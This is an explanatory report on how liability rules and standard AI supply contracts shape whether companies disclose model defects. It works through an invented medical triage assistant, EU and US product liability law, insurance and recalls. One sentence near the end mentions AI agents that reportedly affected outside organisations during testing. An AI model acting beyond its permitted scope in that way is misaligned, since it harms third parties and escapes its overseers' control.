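# How the division of liability along the AI supply chain affects the disclosure of defects

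## Who makes up an AI supply chain, and what counts as disclosing a defect?

An AI supply chain consists of the companies that train a general model, those that adapt it, those that resell access to it and those that offer it to users in a product. When the product does harm, the contracts between these companies and product liability law determine who pays. The same rules also affect what each company stands to gain or lose by revealing a flaw it has found. No published study appears to have measured this effect for AI, so any argument about it has to rest on economic theory, the record of other industries such as cars and software, and what AI companies now report.

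*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to the firms that build applications. The paper defines one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient as downstream. The result looks more like a network than a chain because many firms hold several positions at once. For example, a cloud company may train its own models and resell a competitor's. The map leaves out private deals, in which large customers negotiate who bears a loss.

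Four roles matter most for liability. The developer trains a foundation model, a general model that serves as the base for many products. A reseller, often a cloud provider, sells access to a model it did not train. A fine-tuner trains someone else's model further for a narrower purpose. The deployer uses the finished system or offers it to end users.

Other writers use these words differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the company that adapts the model the "deployer" and the business that runs it the "user". The EU's AI Act has its own terms, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets out in a table. A fine-tuner that builds a model into a product is roughly a "downstream provider". A reseller is closest to a "distributor", though that definition covers AI systems, not models on their own.

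### The triage assistant

This report uses an invented example throughout. A developer trains a model, and a cloud company resells access to it. A software firm buys that access, trains the model further on records of medical appointments, and sells the result as a triage assistant. Patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant tells them how soon to see a doctor. A clinic group puts it on its booking page. The assistant usually works, but it sometimes underestimates how urgent a patient's symptoms are. For example, a man with asthma writes that he has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and the assistant offers him an appointment the next afternoon when he should go to hospital immediately.

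Some real supply chains have this shape. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. The flaw is also realistic. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. The tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers to cases that physicians had judged clear emergencies. Those 64 answers came from only four written cases, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such mistake on textbook emergencies such as stroke.

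Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) later disputed that number in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, after testing six other models on the same four emergencies. The models understated the urgency in 17% of answers to the original exam-style prompt, 50% of free-prose answers to a patient-style message, and 21% of answers when they had to reply to that same message with a single letter. All of the free-prose failures advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow. The replication left out most of the 16 variants, and it does not clear ChatGPT Health, which the team could not test. But a company with both sets of figures could honestly doubt how serious a flaw it had found, or whether it had found one.

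Newer models may do better. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 50 urology cases in August 2026. The models sent between 93% and 100% of the emergencies to hospital, but the urologists who marked the answers rated 28 of the 900 as dangerous. These cases differ too much from the asthma cases for a clean comparison. If such errors are becoming rarer, they are also becoming harder for any one clinic to notice.

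### What each company can see

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the assistant misjudges one emergency in a hundred, and the clinic group handles 50 emergencies a month through it. Staff will see one bad answer every two months on average, and each will look like bad luck. If 300 similar services use the developer's model, together they will produce 150 such answers a month. The developer could see a pattern if the complaints reach it.

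The developer also knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found, but it may not know that anyone uses the model for triage. The fine-tuner knows what it changed. In this example, every patient in its training records ended up with an appointment, so the model may have learned that an appointment is always the right answer. The clinic group sees how the model is used and hears about the ambulance, but it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the base model, the fine-tuning or its own booking page. The reseller knows which customers run which version but very little about patients.

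Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a warning may never reach the business at the end of the chain: companies may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; they may not realise that they have created a risk; or the risk may come from how the parts interact, and so not exist until someone combines them. On the last point, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company generally sees and controls only its own components, and that as changes accumulate it becomes hard to trace a bad output to any one of them. In the triage case, a base model that leans towards middling answers might pass the developer's tests, and the appointment data might look harmless to the fine-tuner, but together they send the asthma patient home.

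This works differently when one company does everything. Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that a firm that builds a system in-house has the most control over it and a clear responsibility for its risks. Such a firm may still keep quiet about a flaw, but it does not need a supplier to tell it what is wrong and has no supplier to blame.

### Flaw, defect and the words for who pays

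"Flaw" is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The assistant therefore had a flaw from the day the clinics switched it on, before it hurt anyone. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, such as the asthma patient's collapse at home.

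A defect is a flaw that makes a product legally defective, usually because the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than a reasonable design would be. Misjudging one emergency in a hundred might be a defect if a cheap fix existed, but might not be if nurses on a telephone line do no better. No one in the supply chain can settle the question alone, and a court may decide it years later. A company that discloses a flaw therefore does so without knowing whether a court will call it a defect.

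Injured people can sue on different grounds, including negligence and strict liability. A company is negligent if it fails to take the care a reasonable company would have taken and that failure causes harm. For example, the patient might show that the fine-tuner sold a triage tool without ever testing it on emergencies. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. What a company knew, and when, is often central to a negligence case but in principle matters less under strict liability.

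Contracts then move the loss between companies. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that the assistant will reach a stated accuracy. The clinic group could claim for a broken warranty even if no patient sued. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from third-party claims. A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other.

Suppose the patient wins $2 million from the clinic group, and the fine-tuner has agreed to indemnify the clinic group for the claim. If the contract caps the fine-tuner's liability at $150,000, including under the indemnity, the clinic group bears the other $1.85 million, even though it is the company that understands the model least. The fine-tuner could retrain the model, but it has only $150,000 at stake unless the patient also sues it directly.

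### Telling a partner, a regulator or the public

Disclosure means telling someone outside the company about a flaw, and a great deal depends on whom.

Telling a business partner is the fastest way to get a defect fixed. For example, the clinic group might write to the fine-tuner, or the developer might warn everyone who builds on the model. Brown cites a proposal from Stanford researchers under which downstream companies would report defects to developers much as programmers report bugs, and developers would notify those companies whenever they update or retire a model. Patients may learn nothing from these exchanges, particularly if the contract makes them confidential.

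A regulator can compare reports from different companies and may have the power to order a product off the market. Public disclosure reaches the patients, other developers whose models may share the flaw, and lawyers looking for clients. A company may be willing to tell its supplier but strongly opposed to telling the public, so a claim that a rule "encourages disclosure" means little unless it specifies the audience.

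Disclosure depends on two earlier steps, looking for flaws and recording them. A fine-tuner that never tests its assistant on emergencies has nothing to disclose about how it handles them. One that finds a flaw in testing but only discusses it on a call leaves little evidence that it knew. Liability could discourage either step, and this would be harder to detect than the suppression of a report, because a suppressed report still exists somewhere. Outsiders can also look for flaws where the terms of service allow it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models and found that six had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

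### What it means to recall a model

A recall is a company's effort to get a dangerous product out of use, or to make it safe, after it has reached customers. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. The Act uses "withdrawal" to mean stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

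A hosted model runs on the developer's or reseller's computers and customers reach it over the internet, so the company that runs it can act on a defect by itself, whereas a car has to go back to the garage. The company can shut the model off, roll back to an earlier version, patch the current one, or leave it alone and warn people. A patch might be a filter that catches any mention of breathing trouble and tells the patient to call an ambulance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists other powers that a host keeps, including monitoring use and revoking a customer's access. The large providers also have routines for retiring old versions. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives notice by email and on a public page and allows customers time to switch. That process suits a planned retirement better than an urgent flaw that could kill someone.

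The supply chain slows the recall of a model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's reselling service, AWS Bedrock, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Bedrock also served one of Cohere's models for eleven months after Cohere had dropped it. Nothing suggests that either model was dangerous, but a dangerous one could stay available in the same way. Fine-tuning adds to the delay. The triage firm built its assistant on one version of the base model, so if the developer corrects the base model by retraining it, the assistant generally does not get the correction until the firm fine-tunes again.

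A developer can also patch a defect instead of disclosing it. Only two of the nine developers flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. If the developer corrects the model in June without saying so, patients are safer from then on, but the clinic group never learns that some of the people it advised in May should have gone to hospital, so it can't warn them.

If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with a copy can run the model, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no one can roll back all the copies. Hosting sites can take the file down, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines keep working. OpenAI could not have reversed its release of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month by the count in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*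 (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer also has no central point from which to observe how people use or adapt the model after download. Fingerprints hidden in the weights may help to trace models derived from it, but the fingerprints are hard to keep intact.

Once a model's weights have been downloaded, the developer can recall it only by publishing a corrected version and a warning, which the people who need them may not read. If the developer does not know that the triage firm exists, it cannot warn the firm without warning the public.

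Suppose the developer's support staff notice a dozen complaints about missed emergencies in one month. A warning might protect patients and spare the developer later lawsuits, but it might also drive away customers and give a claimant evidence. The fine-tuner must also weigh whether it would gain or lose by disclosing a flaw when it looks again at its appointment data, as must the clinic group after the ambulance has left, though each fears a different share of the loss.

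## Who pays under standard AI contracts?

Under the large AI suppliers' standard contracts, the fine-tuner and the deployer bear most of the loss when a product injures someone, while the developer and the reseller bear very little. A small software firm usually accepts the supplier's contract online without changes.

These contracts change often. The OpenAI wording discussed below comes from its May 2025 Services Agreement, which was replaced by a revised version on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, still found the revised version online on 21 October. Its excerpts and summary show the same exclusion of indirect losses, the same cap at twelve months' fees and an indemnity for intellectual property claims. A version for the US government, approved in April 2026, repeats the May 2025 warranty word for word but drops the customer's indemnity, so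 a company signing today should check that clause. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no version date.

### What the developers promise

OpenAI promises that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", meaning the documentation it publishes or gives to customers. Beyond that, it supplies the services "as is", so the customer takes them with their faults. OpenAI does not promise that the output will be accurate, that the service will suit a particular use or "that defects will be corrected". The customer alone is responsible for checking that the output suits the customer's purpose.

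The triage firm could therefore rely on the warranty only if OpenAI's documentation made a false claim about the model. The documentation is unlikely to make claims about medical accuracy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict, describe the services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". The same terms also cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose customers must always verify its information and may not rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient.

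This warranty gives OpenAI a modest reason to publish flaws. If OpenAI discloses in the documentation that the model tends to understate breathing emergencies, a model that does so still conforms to its documentation. But OpenAI can get the same protection without warning anyone, by making no claims about emergencies in the documentation.

Anthropic makes no promise about quality. It warrants only that it has authority to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its own corporate rules. The customer must judge whether the output suits its use, decide where a human should review it, and notify users that factual statements in the output may be false and need checking. The clinic group's booking page would need such a notice, but an asthma patient would not learn from a general caution that the assistant is weak on asthma.

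### Who indemnifies whom

Both developers will defend a customer against certain third-party claims and pay the resulting judgments. These indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's claim that the model copied its text. The asthma patient's claim is for bodily injury, so neither indemnity would cover any of his $2 million.

A fine-tuner may have little protection even against a publisher's claim. OpenAI's indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from someone else's modification of the service, from its combination with other companies' products or from the customer's own content. It also excludes claims that would not have arisen without the customer's application. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the predecessor of the Services Agreement, listed fine-tuning among the exclusions. Anthropic likewise excludes modifications, combinations and customer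 data. The triage assistant is a modified model joined to booking software, so either developer could dispute a claim about it. Their argument would be weaker if the infringement lay entirely in the original training data.

The developers differ more in what they ask of the customer. Under the May 2025 text, the customer must indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims related to "Customer Applications", which are any products the customer connects to OpenAI's models. If the patient sued OpenAI instead of the clinic group and won, the fine-tuner would owe OpenAI the $2 million and its legal fees. The clause makes no exception for errors caused by the base model.

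Anthropic requires less of its customers. They must cover claims related to the data they or their users submit, and claims related to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy, its service-specific terms or its bans on copying and competing. A fine-tuner that followed the rules would normally owe Anthropic nothing for a wrong answer. However, Anthropic could argue that a claim about an answer to a patient relates to the patient's message, which is submitted data. The clause more naturally covers complaints about the data itself, for example that the firm submitted medical records without permission.

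Anthropic also loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of the law. Concealing a known dangerous flaw might fall under one of these exceptions. OpenAI's indemnity clause has no equivalent exceptions, so under the contract's wording OpenAI would keep its indemnity even if it concealed such a flaw, though a court might still refuse to enforce the indemnity.

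### Caps and their exceptions

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. These limits protect the customer too, but neither contract caps indemnities. The fine-tuner's promise to cover claims about its application is therefore uncapped, while OpenAI's liability for a faulty model is normally capped at a year's fees.

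OpenAI also lifts the cap for gross negligence (a serious departure from ordinary care) and wilful misconduct. It accepts no liability for beta services. Anthropic's contract has no exception for gross negligence and expressly applies the cap to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows.

A customer can't remove these limits just by warning the developer. Suppose the fine-tuner writes to the developer in March that the model misses asthma emergencies, the developer does nothing, and the patient collapses in June. Anthropic's cap applies even if the party in breach was "advised in advance of the possibility of the damages". OpenAI's exclusion of indirect losses also applies even if OpenAI knew they were possible. The letter could still help to prove gross negligence against OpenAI, which would lift both limits. OpenAI therefore has some reason to act on written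 reports, and perhaps some reason to prefer not to receive them.

### Buying through a reseller or downloading the weights

In the triage example, the fine-tuner buys access through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest of these, and its customer agreement is harsher on the buyer than either developer's. Under the version updated in June (AWS, 2026), the customer must indemnify AWS and its licensors, which might include the maker of a resold model, for any third-party claim concerning the customer's or its end users' use of the services. The customer also pays AWS's hourly rates for the time its staff spend answering subpoenas about such claims. AWS covers intellectual property claims in return, but it supplies everything "as is" and caps its liability at twelve months' fees for the service concerned.

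In its separate terms for AI services, AWS states that these services "are not medical devices" and are not meant to be used on their own for clinical decisions, and it makes the customer responsible for any liability from such use. The terms also include an intellectual property indemnity for AI output, but it covers only listed AWS products, not Anthropic's Claude.

On AWS Bedrock, Anthropic sells Claude under its own commercial terms, while AWS itself sells models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. A fine-tuner that uses Claude through Bedrock therefore deals with two companies. AWS classes the model as third-party content, and an archived version of Anthropic's *Services Specific Terms* disclaims responsibility for the cloud platform. If the patient was hurt because Bedrock was still serving an outdated version of the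 model, each company could blame the other.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells its models on Bedrock under stricter terms. It expressly excludes liability for personal injury and death, even where it was grossly negligent. For other losses, it caps its liability at six months' fees or $500, whichever is greater. Customers must indemnify Cohere for claims connected with the use of its models in their applications.

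Software firms can pass such terms further down the chain. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) refer customers to the terms of AWS and the model makers for AI models that the software company supplies through Bedrock. To learn who pays, a clinic group in that position would have to read the contracts of companies it has never dealt with.

Open-weight models usually come with a short licence and no other contract. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which was written for free software. Under that licence, DeepSeek supplies the model "as is" and excludes its liability for any claim or damages. Neither side has to indemnify the other or notify it of anything. A triage firm that downloaded R1 would have no contractual claim against anyone upstream. If it rented R1 from AWS instead, AWS's cap and indemnity would also apply.

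### Who pays the $2 million

In the earlier example, the clinic group pays $1.85 million of the patient's $2 million judgment because the fine-tuner's indemnity is capped at $150,000. Suppose the fine-tuner paid its model supplier $60,000 in fees over the past year.

The fine-tuner then tries to recover its $150,000 from the supplier. If the supplier is OpenAI, the fine-tuner must first show a breach of contract, most plausibly that the model did not match its documentation. It must also persuade an arbitrator that the money it owes to a clinic group is a direct loss, because the contract excludes indirect ones. If it succeeds, the contract caps its recovery at $60,000 unless it can prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the supplier is Anthropic, the fine-tuner would struggle to show a breach, because Anthropic makes no promises about quality.

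The clinic group's liability share, the fraction of the loss it finally bears, is therefore 92.5%. The fine-tuner bears between 4.5% and 7.5%, and the developer bears at most 3% and quite possibly nothing. These figures would change if the patient sued the developer directly, because he has signed none of these contracts and their caps do not bind him. The following table shows what would then happen between the supplier and the fine-tuner, assuming a court enforces the standard terms as written.

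| Supplier's terms | Most the supplier would normally owe the fine-tuner | What the fine-tuner owes if the patient wins $2 million from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | $60,000 | $2 million and legal fees |
| Anthropic | $60,000 | Usually nothing, if the fine-tuner followed the usage rules |
| AWS | $60,000 | $2 million and legal fees |
| Cohere on Bedrock | Nothing for injury | $2 million and legal fees |
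| MIT licence | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer can recover the large sums in the last column only up to what the fine-tuner can pay. If the fine-tuner has $500,000 in assets and no insurance, OpenAI or AWS would recover at most that amount and bear the rest. An indemnity from a small company therefore protects a developer much less than its wording suggests.

### Whether anyone must report a flaw

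The contracts do require some notices. Customers must promptly tell OpenAI about unauthorised access to their accounts, and must promptly tell Anthropic about a compromised account or an attack that could harm the service. A company that wants an indemnity must promptly report the legal claim, and under Anthropic's terms it can lose the indemnity if late notice seriously damages the defence. Cohere's customers must report any user who breaks the contract. OpenAI must email a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and AWS generally gives twelve months' notice before it discontinues a material function.

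Neither developer's main agreement requires the developer to tell customers about a flaw in a model, or customers to report one. AWS's section on AI services contains neither duty. The usage policies and data protection terms that these contracts incorporate may add duties.

Suppose OpenAI's staff discover that a model understates asthma emergencies. If they correct the model and it loses no abilities, the clause on updates does not require them to tell the triage firm. If they instead make the model refuse medical questions, the service does less than before, and OpenAI probably has to email the firm about the lost feature, though it does not have to mention the danger that led to the change.

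Customers may report flaws voluntarily. OpenAI may use such feedback without restriction or payment, and Anthropic may use it "without obligation to Customer". Neither company promises to reply or fix anything, so a fine-tuner that spends a week documenting missed emergencies gets no contractual benefit.

These voluntary reports matter because the contracts limit what a developer can learn by itself. OpenAI may not use customers' inputs and outputs to improve its services unless the customers explicitly agree, and Anthropic may not train models on its customers' inputs and outputs. When a firm fine-tunes another company's model on Bedrock, AWS does not let the model's developer access the customised version. Cohere sees how much its Bedrock customers use its models but does not see their data unless they ask for support. These rules protect patients' privacy, but they also mean that a developer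 may not learn how often its model misses emergencies unless the fine-tuners tell it.

### What confidentiality and publicity clauses restrict

A private warning can become confidential information. OpenAI's agreement protects business or technical information that one party marks as confidential or that the other should reasonably understand is confidential. Suppose OpenAI warns the fine-tuner about the asthma flaw in a message marked confidential. The fine-tuner may share it with employees, contractors and agents who need to know, but the clinic group is a customer and does not obviously fit any of these categories. The fine-tuner would need OpenAI's permission to forward the message unless a law required it to do so.

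Breaking this promise of confidentiality could cost the fine-tuner more than an ordinary breach of contract. OpenAI's terms exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, in most disputes but not for breaches of confidentiality, though the overall cap on liability still applies. OpenAI can also ask a court to stop the disclosure. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the fine-tuner not to disclose a defect, even if OpenAI would have given permission.

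If the fine-tuner finds a flaw by itself, it could show the clinic group its failed test cases, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both exclude independently developed information from confidentiality and treat a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's own confidential information. The developer may not pass one triage firm's transcripts to another firm, even if they reveal a flaw, and it is less clear whether the developer may describe the problem in general terms.

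The two developers' publicity clauses also differ. OpenAI's May 2025 text forbids either party to "make any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission, while Anthropic's clause contains no such ban on customers. Under OpenAI's clause, the fine-tuner could warn patients that its assistant misjudges asthma attacks, but would risk a breach by adding that the assistant runs on an OpenAI model. If it left that out, other firms that use the model would not know that the warning concerned them.

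Both companies allow disclosures that the law requires, usually after notice to the other party. Anthropic's terms also oblige the recipient to cooperate with efforts "to prevent or narrow the scope of disclosure". The exception for legally required disclosures does not cover a voluntary report to a regulator. The standard agreements also send disputes to arbitration, which is normally private, so the fine-tuner and the developer could argue about who caused the flaw without creating a court record that other customers could read.

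### What a powerful customer can change

OpenAI has changed its standard terms for at least one customer, the US government. The government's version of the Services Agreement has no customer indemnity, and its liability cap does not apply to personal injury or death resulting from the licensor's negligence. If a federal hospital had bought the model directly and could prove that OpenAI's negligence caused the patient's injury, the $60,000 cap would not apply.

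The example is weak evidence of what a large private hospital could obtain. Federal law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so that clause was probably removed more because of the law than because of bargaining. The injury exception also resembles standard government wording. It refers to the "licensor", a word the agreement otherwise uses for OpenAI's own suppliers.

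The government did not use its position to obtain better information about flaws. The clauses on updates, warranties and liability contain no duty to report flaws, and OpenAI still refuses to promise that defects will be corrected. The confidentiality clause acknowledges that the Freedom of Information Act may require agencies to release documents, but OpenAI must have a chance to object first.

### How insurance affects disclosure

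The clinic group would probably ask its insurers to pay the $1.85 million, and whether they did would depend on the policy. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The group's malpractice insurance is a separate contract and might still cover the claim.

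Insurance can create a duty to report defects where the supply contracts don't, but the report goes to the insurer. The standard American general liability policy requires the policyholder to give notice, as soon as practicable, of an event that may lead to a claim. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, and insurers commonly ask applicants whether they know of circumstances that could lead to a claim. A fine-tuner that had discovered the asthma flaw and left it off the application could lose its coverage, while one that had never tested the assistant on emergencies would have nothing to declare.

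Insurance can also delay a warning to anyone else. Under the standard policy, a company that voluntarily takes on an obligation without the insurer's consent must pay for it itself, and many other policies forbid the policyholder to admit fault. The fine-tuner could tell clinics to "send anyone with breathing trouble to hospital" without admitting anything, but its lawyers might still want the insurer to approve the message first. The assistant would keep advising patients while they waited for approval.

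The standard policy generally excludes the cost of withdrawing a product because of a suspected defect. If the fine-tuner takes the assistant offline, the fine-tuner pays for refunds and repairs itself. If it leaves the assistant running and another patient is hurt, the insurer may pay for the injury, provided the policy has no AI exclusion and the fine-tuner has not forfeited its cover by hiding what it knew.

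## What does product liability law impose that contracts cannot remove?

The asthma patient signed none of the supply contracts, so the liability caps in them do not reduce what he can claim from the developer. Once someone has paid him, the companies can use those contracts to argue over who should bear the cost. How well the law protects him depends on where he lives. EU law now explicitly includes AI systems as products, while American courts decide case by case whether they qualify and the UK is still consulting on it.

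### What counts as a product in the EU

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm their defective products cause to people. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes through an update or the system's own continuous learning. A triage assistant first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules when the firm retrains it.

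Under the Directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the contents of an e-book fall outside the rules. A developer seems to have only a weak defence in arguing that the assistant merely gave the patient bad information, because the preamble makes a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

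The text does not mention foundation models, but they are software, and its definition of a component includes any intangible item that is part of a product or interconnected with it. A model that the assistant reaches over the internet is therefore very probably a component, although no court has ruled on this.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and, if it is meant to prevent harm, whether it failed to do so. A triage assistant is arguably meant to prevent harm. Warnings alone do not make a dangerous product safe, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis would be relevant, but a court could still find medical use foreseeable, particularly if OpenAI knew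 that its customer sold a triage tool.

The patient can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, so if the clinic group loses bookings after the incident, it has to rely on its contracts or other national law.

### Which companies count as manufacturers

The fine-tuner manufactures the assistant, so it is liable for the whole product, including any defective component it built in. The developer is liable as a component manufacturer if the base model was defective and made the assistant defective. The developer has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the fine-tuner's instructions. In the triage case, the developer would blame the fine-tuner's appointment records, and the fine-tuner would reply that the base model already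 tended to give middling answers.

The clinic group becomes a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the assistant and so presents itself as the maker. It could then be strictly liable for a model it has never examined. If it uses the fine-tuner's brand, the patient would probably have to sue the clinic group for negligence under national law.

If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the company that imported the product or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. A reseller that only distributes the model is liable only if the patient cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the reseller to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. But a cloud company that first brings a foreign model onto the EU market might count as its importer, and importers do not have this protection.

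A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk. This gives a developer a reason to keep its risk assessment narrow, since a change it has foreseen is not substantial. The advantage is small, because the developer remains liable for a base model that was defective from the start.

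A company that is liable only as a modifier has a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works better for a car with a new engine than for a neural network. Fine-tuning often adjusts numbers throughout the model, so the triage firm would struggle to identify an unaffected part. The firm could show that the original base model makes the same mistakes on the asthma cases, but a court might not accept that as enough. It would also need access to that base model, which the developer may have retired.

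### Liability after release

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under the Directive, a software maker loses this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company. A developer that hosts its model is therefore liable if an update makes the model worse at recognising asthma attacks. The Directive creates no separate duty to supply updates, but a developer that leaves a dangerous model unpatched may have to pay for the resulting harm.

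Control also extends to modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service and runs the training on its own computers, the patient could argue that the developer consented to the modification and so cannot avoid liability by blaming the fine-tuner. Selling this service goes further than making integration technically possible or failing to prohibit it, which the preamble says do not amount to consent.

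It is less clear whether the Directive covers open-weight models. It does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the original maker is not. DeepSeek gives away the weights of R1 but also sells access to its models, so a court might consider the release commercial. Developers of open-weight models also often withhold their training data and part of their code, so a court might decide that such a model is not open-source software. If the Directive applies, the developer has a good reason to publish a corrected version, because it is not liable for the lack of a safety update that it supplied but the product's owner failed to install.

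### Who finally pays in the EU

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can demand the full amount from any of them. No contract or national law may limit or exclude their liability to him. OpenAI's cap and AWS's "as is" clause therefore have no effect on his claim. The company that pays him can seek recovery from the others under national law.

Suppose a European court awards the patient the same $2 million and attributes 60% of the harm to the base model and 40% to the fine-tuning. The fine-tuner has $500,000 and no insurance. The patient collects everything from the developer, which recovers $500,000 from the fine-tuner and bears the remaining $1.5 million, or 75%. When the patient sued only the clinic group and the standard contracts determined how the loss was shared, the developer bore at most 3%.

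An indemnity would not help the developer here. It would raise the developer's claim against the fine-tuner from $800,000 to $2 million, but the fine-tuner would still have only $500,000. If the fine-tuner had $2 million of insurance, the indemnity could shift the whole loss back to the fine-tuner.

It is unclear whether EU law allows a large developer to shift the loss in this way. The ban on limiting liability applies only "in relation to the injured person", which suggests that companies may divide the cost among themselves as they like. But the Directive makes an exception for small software makers, which under EU rules have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree not to seek recovery from that firm. A fine-tuner could argue that this exception would be pointless if large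 developers could obtain the same promise. The Directive leaves recovery between companies to national law, so courts in different countries may reach different answers.

The exception could help the triage firm if a hospital software company built the assistant into a larger product. The firm could then ask that company to waive recovery, but the patient could still sue the firm directly.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

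An EU directive works through national laws, and a patient generally cannot sue a private company under the directive alone. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's overview from about September 2026, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished their legislation and twelve other states as having drafts. Germany has since finished too. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the bill had passed.

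*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until it did, Austrian courts would have to apply the old law and interpret it in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording allowed. The laws of countries that have already transposed the directive may also differ. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a business lobby group asked the European Commission for guidance on when courts should presume a defect, and participants at a roundtable in March warned that inconsistent national laws would increase litigation.

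The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to sue companies that were at fault by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had led to the harmful output.

Several members of the European Parliament have since called for new liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of them, Brando Benifei, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly affected outside organisations during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that these politicians think people and European businesses are not fully protected against such experiments. The product liability rules indeed give businesses no claim, and they let a developer defend itself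 by proving that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly argued that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

### Product or service in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Strict liability covers products but generally not services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after two people relied on its mushroom guide and fell gravely ill. The court decided that the information in a book is not a product. A developer could use this case against the asthma patient, who also relied on written advice. The patient would reply that the defect is in how the software ranks symptoms, not in any idea it expresses.

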